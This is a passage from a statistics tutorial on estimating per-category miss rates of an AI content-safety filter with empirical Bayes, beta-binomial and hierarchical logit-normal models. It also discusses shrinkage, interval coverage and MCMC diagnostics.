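$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\,[\,1+(n-1)\rho\,],\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

The bracketed term is the design effect from the last section, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between verdicts within a class. The calculation below uses the counts from Waibl and colleagues (15, 12, 9, 7, 7, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 misses per 100).

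1. The mean of the eleven rates is 56/1,100, or 5.09%.
2. Their sample variance, with a divisor of 10, is 0.00273.
3. If all classes had the same true rate, the variance would be about $0.0509\times0.9491/100=0.000483$. The observed variance is 5.65 times as large.
4. Setting $1+99\rho=5.65$ gives $\rho=0.0470$.
5. Then $a+b=1/0.0470-1=20.3$, so $a=0.0509\times20.3=1.03$ and $b=19.3$.

The standard deviation of the true rates under this prior is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)\rho}$, or 4.8 percentage points, almost as large as their mean. The distribution is very lopsided, with low miss rates for most classes and rates above 14.7% for about one in twenty.

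A class with 100 items gets a weight of $100/120.3=0.83$ on its own rate. The table shows the estimates and their one-sided 95% upper bounds. The "alone" column uses the exact binomial bound, and the "pooled" column uses the 95th percentile of the posterior.

| Class | Own rate | Pooled estimate | Upper bound, alone | Upper bound, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 15% | 13.3% | 22.2% | 18.7% |
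| Integrity and quality | 12% | 10.8% | 18.7% | 15.8% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 12.8% |
| Harmful manipulation; privacy | 7% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| Physical harm; illegal activities | 2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Cyber; harm to minors | 1% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Sexual content; CBRN | 0% | 0.9% | 2.95% | 2.5% |
| New class, 0 of 20 | 0% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 7.5% |

Pooling changes the estimates for the eleven real classes only modestly. Hate speech moves from 15% to 13.3%, and CBRN from 0% to 0.9%. Each class has 100 items, so its estimate depends mostly on its own data.

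The last row shows a hypothetical twelfth category with only 20 test items and no misses. Pooling gives the category's own data a weight of 0.50 and lowers its upper bound from 13.9% to 7.5%. Without pooling, the evaluator would need about 38 items with no misses to get a bound that low, so the other eleven classes lower the bound as much as about 18 extra clean items would. This improvement depends on the new category being exchangeable with the old ones, which it isn't if the evaluator added it because users had complained that the filter kept missing such requests.

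### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

Every pooled estimate in the table has a bias, so it may seem odd to call the set an improvement. The gain comes from variance. Suppose the estimate for class $k$ puts weight $w$ on its own rate and $1-w$ on a fixed value $\mu$, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the sampling variance of its own rate. The expected squared error is

$$w^2\sigma_k^2+(1-w)^2(\theta_k-\mu)^2.$$

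The first term is the remaining variance, and the second is the squared bias. If $\sigma^2$ is the average sampling variance across classes and $\tau^2$ is the average squared distance of the true rates from $\mu$, then the weight $w=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ minimizes the average squared error, reducing it from $\sigma^2$ to $w\sigma^2$. With the variances that the beta-binomial model implies, this weight equals $n/(n+a+b)$.

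If the eleven true rates equaled the observed ones, the weight of 0.83 would cut the total expected squared error by about 15%. With only 20 items per class, the matching weight of 0.50 would cut it by about 48%.

That argument takes $w$ as given, whereas in practice the same data have to supply it. James and Stein showed in 1961 that the improvement survives. For normally distributed estimates $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ with a known common variance $\sigma^2$, they multiplied every estimate by

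$$1-\frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_k Y_k^2}.$$

This shrinks all the estimates towards zero, by an amount that depends on how far from zero they lie as a group. With three or more quantities, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw estimates whatever the true values are. Shrinking towards the group's average instead requires at least four quantities for the same guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the quantities are unrelated, which is why people call the result Stein's paradox. But when unrelated quantities lie far apart, the shrinkage factor is close to 1 and the gain is tiny.

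Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, reviewed the formula as an empirical Bayes method and applied it to three problems. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in different places, and studied a statistical test by simulation. In all three cases, the squared error was less than half that of the raw averages.

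The theorem doesn't apply exactly to a content filter, because it assumes normal errors with a known, equal variance, and a count of zero or one in 100 is far from normal. But the formula above for the expected squared error doesn't require normality, so pooling still adds some bias but reduces variance.

A beta prior can be used even if the true rates of the eleven harm categories are fixed, rather than drawn at random from a beta distribution. *Hierarchical Bayes Modeling for Large-Scale Inference* (Yekutieli and Weinstein, 2019) explains why, using an argument that goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins. If a rule applies the same formula to each class's count, its average loss over the classes equals its expected loss for one class picked at random from the list. The rate of that randomly picked class is a random variable whose distribution is the collection of true rates. The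 best rule of this kind is therefore the Bayes rule with that collection as its prior, whatever the fixed rates are. Empirical Bayes approximates this rule by estimating the collection from the data, so a beta distribution only has to describe the collection reasonably well.

What all of this minimizes is an average, and an individual class can lose. Shrinkage raises the expected squared error of class $k$ whenever

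$$(\theta_k-\mu)^2>\frac{1+w}{1-w}\,\sigma_k^2.$$

At the fitted values, pooling increases the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for a class with 100 items if its true miss rate is below about 1.3% or above about 17.7%. Suppose the true rate for CBRN is 0.1%. The typical error is then 0.3 percentage points for its own observed rate and 0.9 points for the pooled estimate. This error makes the filter look worse than it is, which may be tolerable for CBRN. For the class with the highest miss rate, pooling makes the filter look better than it is, and the checks described later address how to catch this. Efron and Morris's factor of two therefore describes the improvement across all the batters together and is not guaranteed for any one of them.

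### Moments, likelihood and an estimated spread of zero

The main alternative to matching moments is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable. The unknown rates drop out by integration, and the likelihood is

$$L(a,b)=\prod_k\binom{n_k}{x_k}\frac{\mathrm{B}(a+x_k,\,b+n_k-x_k)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}(a,b)=\int_0^1 v^{a-1}(1-v)^{b-1}\,dv$ is the beta function. For the filter's counts the maximum lies at about $a=0.84$ and $b=15.7$. The prior is thus worth 16.6 items instead of 20.3. Hate speech becomes 13.6%, CBRN 0.7%, and the bound for the twelfth category 7.2%. Nobody should care which of the two fits produced these numbers.

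The moment fit takes a minute with a calculator, but it uses only the mean and variance of the rates, so a single extreme class can change it substantially. Leaving out the hate speech class raises $a+b$ from 20 to 26. The moment fit also needs a choice of weights when the classes have different numbers of items, whereas maximum likelihood weights them automatically. Maximum likelihood needs numerical optimization, which can fail when errors are rare. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026) simulated collections of medical trials with event rates of 1% to 5%, where many trials had no events at all. The standard beta-binomial fit converged in around 95% of runs in most settings, and some of the fits that converged gave absurdly large effects. With event rates of 1% and typically three trials, its 95% intervals for the treatment effect contained the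 true value about 90% of the time.

Both methods share a more serious failure. They can estimate the between-class spread as zero, which turns partial pooling into complete pooling. The filter's six best classes, for example, have 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 misses. Their mean miss rate is 1%, and the variance of the six counts is 0.8, while binomial chance alone would produce 0.99. Because the observed rates vary *less* than they would if all six true rates were identical, the moment equation gives a negative $\rho$, which analysts usually replace with zero. The likelihood keeps rising as $a+b$ grows, so an optimizer either stops at some huge value or fails to converge. Both methods then give each class's own data zero weight and estimate 1% for all six classes.

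The data do not support that conclusion. A class with a true miss rate of 0.5% shows at least as many misses as a class with a rate of 1.5% in 38% of paired tests with 100 items each, so six such classes can easily look identical when their rates differ threefold. Worse, a prior with zero spread, if treated as known, puts all its probability on a single rate. The credible interval for CBRN would then be 1% to 1%, and a zero-width interval is the same problem that ruled out the Wald method.

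Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, point out that such zeros are "not rare". They add that the standard method for attaching an uncertainty to a maximum likelihood estimate fails in these cases. The method uses the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, and a likelihood that is highest at the edge of the permitted range has no proper peak. Mathes and colleagues remark that random-effects analyses of rare events often fall back to a single common effect, and argue that the beta-binomial model never does this. This is strictly true, since any finite $a+b$ leaves some spread, but the spread becomes negligible when the fitted $a+b$ grows towards infinity.

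Several repairs keep the estimate away from zero:

- Morris and Tang work with the normal version of the model, where $A$ is the variance of the true values. They multiply the likelihood by $A$ before maximizing it. The product is zero at $A=0$, so the maximum has to lie above zero. In his reply to commentators, Morris (2011), in *Rejoinder*, stresses that the adjusted curve has no meaning of its own. It is a quick way to approximate the average of the distribution instead of its peak, and the good coverage of the resulting intervals relies on a flat prior for $A$.
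- Li and Lahiri proposed a different multiplier. According to *Discussion of "Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization"* (2011), it gave less biased shrinkage factors in their simulations and corresponds to a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$.
- Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, set a floor under the estimated spread. If all $K$ classes have the same sampling variance, the floor is $2/K$ times that variance, which guarantees each class a weight of at least $2/(K+2)$ on its own data.

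For the six classes, the floor gives a weight of 0.25 to each class's own observed error rate. The estimates then range from 0.75% for the classes with no misses to 1.25% for those with two. They are still shrunk heavily, but unexpected later results in one class could show up in its estimate.

Analyzing all eleven classes together avoids the problem here because the error rates for hate speech and CBRN clearly differ. This won't always work, since an evaluator whose filter does well on every class will have only classes like the best six.

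### Why the plug-in intervals are too short

The pooled bounds in the table are calculated as if $a=1.03$ and $b=19.3$ were known exactly, but both are estimates from eleven classes. The sample size for learning how classes differ is eleven, no matter how many items each class has.

Eleven classes provide little information about $a+b$. By a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, the counts are compatible with any value from 5 to 45. If the evaluator fixes $a+b$ at 5 or 45 and refits $a$, the results change as follows.

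| | $a+b=5$ | Moment fit, 20.3 | $a+b=45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, estimate | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| CBRN, estimate | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| CBRN, 95% upper bound | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The estimate for CBRN varies by a factor of more than three, and the plug-in bound of 2.5% doesn't account for any of that variation. At the right-hand end, the pooled bound is higher than the 2.95% calculated from CBRN's data alone. The evaluator may therefore not have learned anything new about CBRN's upper limit from pooling.

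Carl Morris proposed a correction in 1983 for the normal model. It adds to each class's posterior variance a term proportional to

$$\frac{2\,(1-w)^2\,(Y_k-\mu)^2}{K-2},$$

where $Y_k$ is the class's own estimate. The term is large when there are few classes, when the shrinkage is strong, and when the class lies far from the common mean, since a mistake about the weight matters most there. Corrections of this general sort can work with few groups. In the simulations of *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025), two kinds of corrected interval had close to nominal coverage with only 15 areas. The exception was that one of them fell short in the group of areas with the noisiest data, which is where people most want to pool.

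An evaluator can also test the intervals directly with a routine in the *Rgbp* software. The routine takes the fitted prior as the truth, generates many artificial datasets from it, refits the model to each, and counts how often the intervals contain the rates that generated the data. Tak and colleagues also replace the single best-fitting prior with an average over plausible ones, starting from a flat prior on $1/(a+b)$. For binomial counts, this works only if at least two classes have both errors and correct verdicts. The filter has nine such classes. Averaging over the prior is a step towards the full Bayesian treatment in the next section.

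### Robust intervals and average coverage

Even if the prior's mean and spread were estimated perfectly, its assumed shape could be wrong. The true rates might not follow a beta distribution, or a normal distribution on some other scale. For example, most classes might have nearly the same error rate while one has a much higher rate.

The shape of the prior matters much less for the estimates than for the intervals. The formula for the expected squared error involved only the average squared distance from $\mu$, so the gain in total error doesn't depend on the shape, but coverage does. Armstrong and colleagues find that a nominal 95% interval of the standard *parametric* kind, which assumes normally distributed true values, can have coverage as low as $1-1/1.96^2$, or 74%. The worst case arises when shrinkage is almost complete and a few units lie far from all the others. Xie (2026) proves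 a related result in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* for methods that assume no shape for the prior. As the number of units grows, their estimates of the posterior mean can improve almost as fast as an ordinary average, but their estimates of the posterior's 2.5% and 97.5% points can improve only at a logarithmic rate, which is extremely slow.

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual shrunken estimate and widen the interval around it just enough to be safe for any shape. Suppose $Y_k$ is normal with mean $\theta_k$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The shrunken estimate has a standard error of $w\sigma$ and a bias of $(1-w)(\mu-\theta_k)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the bias in units of standard errors, $b_k$. An interval that extends $\chi$ standard errors to each side then misses the true value with probability

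$$r(b_k,\chi)=\Phi(-\chi-b_k)+\Phi(-\chi+b_k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody knows the individual $b_k$, because they depend on the true values. But their average square is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, and the data do allow an estimate of that. Armstrong and colleagues search over all distributions of $b$ with this average square for the one that makes the average of $r(b,\chi)$ largest. They then choose $\chi$ so that even this worst case gives 5%. Their recommended version also uses the fourth moment of the true values, which rules out some extreme shapes and shortens the intervals.

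The robust interval is usually only slightly longer than the parametric one. If the weight $w$ is at least 0.1 and the true values are normally distributed, it is at most 11.4% longer. Armstrong and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that the parametric interval's coverage is at most five percentage points too low when the weight is 0.3 or more. Under the filter's fitted prior, a class reaches that weight with nine items. At 100 items the weight is 0.83, and the robust interval would be only about 1% wider. For this dataset, the shape of the prior therefore matters much less than the uncertainty about $a+b$.

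The guarantee is about *average coverage*, and it is weaker than the one behind the Clopper–Pearson interval. With the true rates held fixed, it states that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(\theta_k\in \text{interval}_k)\ge 95\%.$$

Ten classes with 99.5% coverage and one with 50% satisfy this, since their average is 95%. The class with 50% would be one whose true rate lies far from the common mean, and the evaluator can't tell from the intervals which one it is. Armstrong and colleagues show that the poorly covered units are nearly the same ones for which the shrunken estimate has a larger expected error than the raw one. Someone who accepts the shrunken estimates has therefore already accepted worse results for those units. Armstrong and colleagues also explain that a different interval method can't avoid this tradeoff, because earlier work by Pratt implies that 95% intervals with guaranteed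 coverage for every unit can be at most 15% shorter than the ordinary ones, even in the most favorable case.

The beta-binomial bounds have the same weakness. Suppose the true miss rate of the twelfth category is 20%. The fitted prior gives such a class a chance of between 1% and 2%, which is low but not negligible. The pooled "95%" upper bound falls below 20% whenever the filter misses three or fewer of 20 test items, which happens 41% of the time. The exact bound fails at most 5% of the time at any true rate. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different prior on binomial rates. The coverage of its credible intervals depends on the number of items, the true rate, and how far that rate is from the center of the prior.

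Average coverage is also guaranteed only for the whole list, not for a part that the evaluator picks out after seeing the results, such as the classes with no misses. For such a part, an evaluator could use the version of the interval that Armstrong and colleagues offer for units whose raw estimates fall in a range fixed beforehand.

The evidence that robust intervals work comes mostly from settings with many more units than a harm taxonomy has. Armstrong and colleagues simulated 100, 200 and 500 units under 24 designs. With normal errors, the average coverage of their recommended robust intervals never fell below 91.8%, while the coverage of the parametric intervals fell as low as 79%. With only ten observations per unit and skewed errors, which a filter with a low miss rate also has, the robust intervals' coverage dropped to 87.8%. In Xie's simulations, the parametric intervals were usually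 the shortest, but their coverage could be well below 95%. The robust intervals that used only the spread were often wider than necessary, and intervals from a fully nonparametric prior came closest to the nominal coverage. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to language model benchmarks with 40 to more than 200 subgroups. Average coverage was at least 90% in most cases, and the intervals were about 20% narrower than those computed separately for each subgroup.

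The published method also has two problems when applied to raw miss rates. First, it needs a standard error for each class, and the usual formula gives zero for a class with no misses. The method would then put full weight on the observed 0% and return an interval of zero width. Second, it assumes that the spread of the true rates is unrelated to the standard errors, but for proportions a low rate brings a small standard error. One solution is to analyze the arcsine of the square root of each rate, whose variance is about $1/(4n)$ whatever the rate, though this approximation is poor when a class has only one or two expected misses. The other is to replace the normal formula for $r$ with one based on the counts, which Armstrong and colleagues' general version permits. *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) tested robust intervals on simulated counts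 from 1,000 units and found them clearly shorter than exact intervals for each unit alone, but still longer than necessary.

Eleven classes give too little information about how classes differ, and none of these refinements can add more. The pooled estimates are useful for ranking the classes or predicting the total number of misses. For a claim about CBRN alone, only the exact bound of 2.95% has a guarantee.

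## Fit a hierarchical Bayesian model

With data from eleven classes, $a+b$ is uncertain by a factor of nine, but the pooled bounds are calculated as if the fitted value were known. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* accounts for this uncertainty by giving the parameters of the shared prior a prior distribution. Each class's estimate is then an average over the plausible values of those parameters, weighted by how well each value explains the counts.

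### Average over the uncertain spread

A spreadsheet can do the calculation when only one quantity is uncertain. You can fix the mean of the beta prior at 5.09%, the filter's overall miss rate in the counts from Waibl and colleagues, and let $a+b$ be 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, each with a prior probability of one fifth.

1. For each value, set $a=0.0509\,(a+b)$ and calculate the likelihood $L(a,b)$ of the eleven counts with the formula from the last section.
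2. Multiply each likelihood by one fifth and divide by the sum of the five products. This gives the posterior weight of each value.
3. For each value, calculate the class's pooled estimate, $(a+x)/(a+b+100)$.
4. Average the five estimates, using the posterior weights.

| $a+b$ | Likelihood, relative to the highest | Posterior weight | Hate speech | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 14.5% | 0.24% |
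| 10 | 0.69 | 0.333 | 14.1% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.483 | 13.3% | 0.85% |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.130 | 12.2% | 1.45% |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 10.6% | 2.26% |
| Weighted average | | | 13.5% | 0.78% |

Both averages lie between the two empirical Bayes estimates, which were 13.3% and 13.6% for hate speech and 0.9% and 0.7% for CBRN. Averaging the five posterior distributions in the same way leaves the 95% upper bound for CBRN at about 2.5%.

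The results barely change because each class has 100 items of its own. About 95% of the weight falls on the values 10, 20 and 40, and the estimate for hate speech changes by only two points across them. The posterior variance of a class's rate is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five estimates. Empirical Bayes leaves out the second term, which is about 5% of the total variance for hate speech and 17% for CBRN.

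The prior weights don't change the estimates much either. If each value of $a+b$ had twice the prior weight of the one before it, the estimates would be 13.1% and 1.0%. If each had half the prior weight of the one before it, they would be 13.8% and 0.6%.

Averaging does not always widen a bound. For the hypothetical twelfth class, with no misses in 20 items, averaging gives an estimate of 2.3% and an upper bound of 7.2%. These are slightly below the plug-in values of 2.6% and 7.5% because the posterior gives more weight to 10 than to 40.

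The difference from empirical Bayes is larger when the fitted spread is zero. For the filter's six best classes, which have at most two misses each, both empirical Bayes fits estimated 1% for every class, with no uncertainty. With a grid that has a mean of 1% and values of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 for $a+b$, the averaged estimates range from 0.6% for the classes with no misses to 1.4% for those with two. How much the estimates differ depends on the choice of prior, because the posterior weights (0.03, 0.09, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.38) are still rising at the end of the grid, and a longer grid would bring the estimates closer together.

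The grid also keeps the mean fixed, although the average of eleven rates this varied has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A fuller calculation would vary the mean too, but each additional unknown multiplies the size of the grid. DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, faced this problem with rare side effects in eight pooled clinical studies. His model has four unknown spreads, and trying 15 values for each would make more than 50,000 combinations, nearly all with negligible weight. He instead searched for the region with high posterior probability and averaged over 33 combinations chosen from it.

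### The logit-normal model

Most hierarchical models for error rates replace the beta distribution with a normal distribution on the log-odds. The log-odds of a rate $\theta$ are $\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, also written $\text{logit}(\theta)$, and can be any real number. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 15% has −1.73, 5% has −2.94 and 1% has −4.60. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which for small rates is nearly the same as multiplying the rate by that factor.

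The *logit-normal model* for the filter is

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_k &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_k,\theta_k)\\
\text{logit}(\theta_k) &\sim \text{Normal}(m,\tau)\\
m &\sim \text{Normal}(-3,\,1.5)\\
\tau &\sim \text{Exponential}(1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the binomial model for the misses in each class. In the second, each class's log-odds come from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, so $\tau$ is how much the log-odds vary between classes. The last two lines are the priors on $m$ and $\tau$.

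The prior on $m$ describes a typical class. Its center corresponds to a miss rate of 4.7%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.3% to 49%. This prior is vague, but it gives more probability to rates near 5% than to rates near 95%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses the same kind of model in software for deciding when an evaluation has enough data, with a default prior of Normal(0, 1.5) for $m$. This default puts 95% of its probability on rates between 5% and 95%, which suits a test of a model's abilities but not a filter that misses one harmful request in twenty. By a rough calculation, it would raise the estimated typical miss rate for the eleven classes from 3% to about 4%. Users of the software can move the default's center if they have earlier results.

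The median class can have a lower miss rate than the average across classes, because a few classes with high rates raise the mean. If $m=-3.46$ and $\tau=1.28$, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds under the beta prior fitted earlier, the median class has a miss rate of 3.0%, but the mean rate is 5.7%. To report an average, an evaluator should therefore convert the log-odds to rates before averaging.

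The meaning of $\tau$ is easier to see in error rates. Suppose the typical class has a miss rate of 5%.

| $\tau$ | Middle 95% of classes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1–6.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9–12.3% |
| 1 | 0.7–27% |
| 2 | 0.1–73% |

### Choose a prior for the spread

With five to fifteen classes, the counts provide little information about $\tau$. Even if an evaluator knew every class's true rate exactly, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ would run from 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate with five classes, from 0.70 to 1.75 times with eleven, and from 0.73 to 1.6 times with fifteen. The posterior for $\tau$ therefore depends heavily on the prior, and some priors that look neutral strongly favor certain values of $\tau$.

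The main danger is that the posterior puts all its probability near a spread $\tau$ of zero. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) explains that this happens when the prior is uniform on $\ln\tau$. That prior has infinite weight near zero, and no amount of data from a fixed set of groups can completely exclude zero, because the likelihood approaches a positive number there. The grids above use a truncated version of this prior, since $\tau$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{a+b}$ and equal weights on doubling values of $a+b$ are therefore equal weights on evenly spaced values of $\ln\tau$. Stopping at 80 does no harm with eleven classes, because complete pooling makes their counts about four million times less likely than $a+b=20$ does. With the six best classes, complete pooling has the highest likelihood, so the stopping point determines the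 answer.

The inverse-gamma prior on $\tau^2$, with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001, used to be a popular default, but it has nearly the same fault. Gelman demonstrates this with the results of test coaching in eight schools. A uniform prior on the standard deviation of the schools' effects gives a posterior that covers values up to about 20 points, with a thin tail beyond. The inverse-gamma prior has a sharp peak near zero, and so does the resulting posterior, which shrinks the schools' effects more strongly towards each other.

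Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation. The posterior is proper if there are at least three groups, but with fewer than about five, the model tends to overestimate the spread and pool too little. With only the first three schools, the posterior had a tail of implausibly large values. A half-Cauchy prior, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, removed most of this tail. Gelman set its scale a little above the largest spread that seemed likely.

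For a filter, classes without misses make the upper tail of $\tau$ worse. As $\tau$ grows, the probability of seeing no misses in a class approaches one half instead of zero, so these classes cannot rule out a very large spread. Ruling it out requires classes with both misses and correct verdicts.

The table compares four priors. The fitted beta prior suggests that $\tau$ is about 1.3 for the filter, and the eleven-class interval around that value runs from about 0.9 to 2.3. The last column gives each prior's density at 0.9 divided by its density at 2.3.

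| Prior on $\tau$ | Median | 95th percentile | Density ratio, 0.9 to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 9 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 7,800 |

The first three priors give the lower value more weight, but less than ten times as much. On the grid, a sixteenfold difference in prior weight between the smallest and largest values moved the CBRN estimate by about 0.2 points, so the choice among these three hardly matters for the filter. The scale matters much more than the shape. Halving the scale of the half-normal prior makes large spreads almost impossible, because its tail falls off so fast that data from eleven classes can't easily outweigh it.

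The half-Cauchy prior has the opposite weakness, since it gives a 5% chance to spreads above 12.7, where nearly every class would have a miss rate close to 0% or 100%. Data from eleven classes correct this, but data from three might not. The exponential prior is a reasonable compromise for a filter because it allows a spread of 2 or 3 but gives very little probability to a spread of 12.

*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, a 2021 simulation study, compared inverse-gamma priors, the older default, with half-$t$ priors, which include the half-Cauchy. The half-$t$ priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings. The inverse-gamma intervals were shorter, and coverage was generally similar.

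### How software fits the model

The logit-normal model has no simple formula for the posterior, and with eleven classes it has 13 unknowns, which is too many for a grid. Software therefore uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) to produce thousands of random draws from the posterior. Each draw contains a value for $m$, $\tau$ and each of the eleven miss rates. The average of the CBRN values is the estimate for CBRN, and their 95th percentile is the upper bound. The draws can also be used to compare classes. For instance, the posterior probability that hate speech has a higher miss rate than integrity and quality is the share of draws in which it does. Under the fitted beta prior, that probability is about 73%.

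Most current software uses *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the current set of values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lower where the posterior probability is higher. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. The slope of the surface guides the ball, so it can travel far and still reach plausible values.

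Several numbers show whether the draws represent the posterior. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework for AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, run four separate chains of draws. They discard the first 2,000 draws of each as a warm-up and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. Then they check the following:

- *Divergences* are paths on which the small steps stopped following the surface. They usually mean that the sampler cannot enter some narrow region, so the draws leave it out. There should be none, or very few.
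- *R-hat* compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each one. A value of 1.00 means that chains with different starting points have reached the same distribution.
- The *effective sample size* here counts draws instead of test items. Successive draws resemble each other, just as paraphrases of one prompt do, so it can be far smaller than the number of draws.

These checks only concern the calculation. A badly chosen model can pass all of them, and the checks of the model itself come later.

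### Why the non-centered form helps

Divergences are common in hierarchical models with sparse data because the posterior is shaped like a funnel. When $\tau$ is 2, the log-odds of the classes can spread over about eight units, but when $\tau$ is 0.1, they all have to lie within a few tenths of $m$. A step size that suits the wide part of the funnel is much too large for the narrow part, so the sampler misses the small values of $\tau$ and underestimates the amount of pooling.

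The *non-centered* form avoids most of this by writing the second line of the model as

$$\text{logit}(\theta_k)=m+\tau z_k,\qquad z_k\sim\text{Normal}(0,1).$$

The model is the same, but the sampler now works with $z_k$, the number of standard deviations between a class and the center. The prior for $z_k$ has the same width whatever $\tau$ is. If a class has few items, its posterior for $z_k$ stays close to that prior, and the funnel disappears. The original form can be better with plenty of data, because the counts then fix $\theta_k$ almost exactly, so every change in $\tau$ requires a matching change in $z_k$, which creates a new narrow region. A filter with zero or one miss in most classes is usually closer to the sparse case.

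### Predict an untested class

The model can also predict the miss rate of a class that nobody has tested. For each posterior draw of $m$ and $\tau$, the software draws a new $z$ and converts $m+\tau z$ to a miss rate. Together, these rates are the prediction for the new class.

The five-value grid can do the same by averaging the beta priors instead of the posteriors. It predicts a miss rate of 5.1% for a twelfth harm category, with a 95% upper bound of 15.9%, compared with 14.7% from the plug-in prior. It gives a 51% chance that the filter will miss none of the first 20 items in this category. A full fit would give somewhat more uncertain predictions, since the grid keeps the mean fixed.

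Testing more items in the existing classes would narrow the prediction for a new class very little, because even if their true rates were known exactly, a new class could still differ from the average by as much as they do. Testing more classes improves the estimates of $m$ and $\tau$, but the evaluator can only learn the new class's own rate by testing items from it. The prediction also assumes that the new class is exchangeable with the existing ones.

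### Add subcategories and repeated runs

Harm categories often have subcategories. Self-harm, for example, includes suicide and eating disorders. If $j$ numbers the subcategories of category $k$, the model becomes

$$\text{logit}(\theta_{kj})=m+\tau_1u_k+\tau_2v_{kj},$$

where each $u$ and $v$ has a standard normal distribution. A subcategory with few items moves mainly towards its own category, and the category moves towards the overall center. The two spreads determine how strongly. If $\tau_1=1.2$ and $\tau_2=0.5$, the total spread is 1.3, as for the filter, and the log-odds of two subcategories in the same category have a correlation of $1.44/1.69=0.85$. Results for suicide would then reveal much more about eating disorders than results for malware would.

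If the evaluator runs each item several times, a third term of the same kind can represent individual items, so that ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten independent prompts. This only helps if the repeated answers vary, so one verdict per item is enough for Qwen3Guard.

Each level adds another spread to estimate. Even if every category has only two subcategories, data from many categories can together provide an estimate of $\tau_2$. But if a level has only two units in total, the estimate of its spread depends almost entirely on the prior.

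### What HiBayES shows

Luettgau and colleagues apply models like these to AI benchmarks. They argue that hierarchical models give robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because each estimate also uses data from related evaluations. They give three examples of how to build such models, but little evidence for that claim.

The first example tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated accuracies are 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) for coding and 84% (83% to 85%) for reasoning. The usual standard errors are much narrower than these intervals, and Luettgau and colleagues call them overconfident, but one standard error on either side of an estimate gives only about 68% coverage. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, practically the same as the Bayesian ones. With over a thousand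 items in each group, pooling has almost no effect.

The overall accuracy does differ: the average over all items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. They differ because they weight the domains differently, not because the model's estimate is more accurate. An evaluator who wants the two domains to count equally can average their two rates without fitting the model.

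The second example adds GPT-4o and divides each domain into two benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. The model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within language models. It finds the same differences on two of the benchmarks as ordinary $t$-tests do.

Only the third example has small groups, though it still has 11,650 observations in total. It covers four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with ten runs per task and setting. On most tasks, the language models either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models with WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. A model with beta-binomial errors, which gives each observed group its own success probability, did better than one with plain binomial errors and one that ignored reasoning effort and task difficulty. This is good evidence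 that repeated runs need a term for variation between tasks. None of the three examples compares the estimates with known true rates, so they don't show that pooling improves accuracy in small groups.

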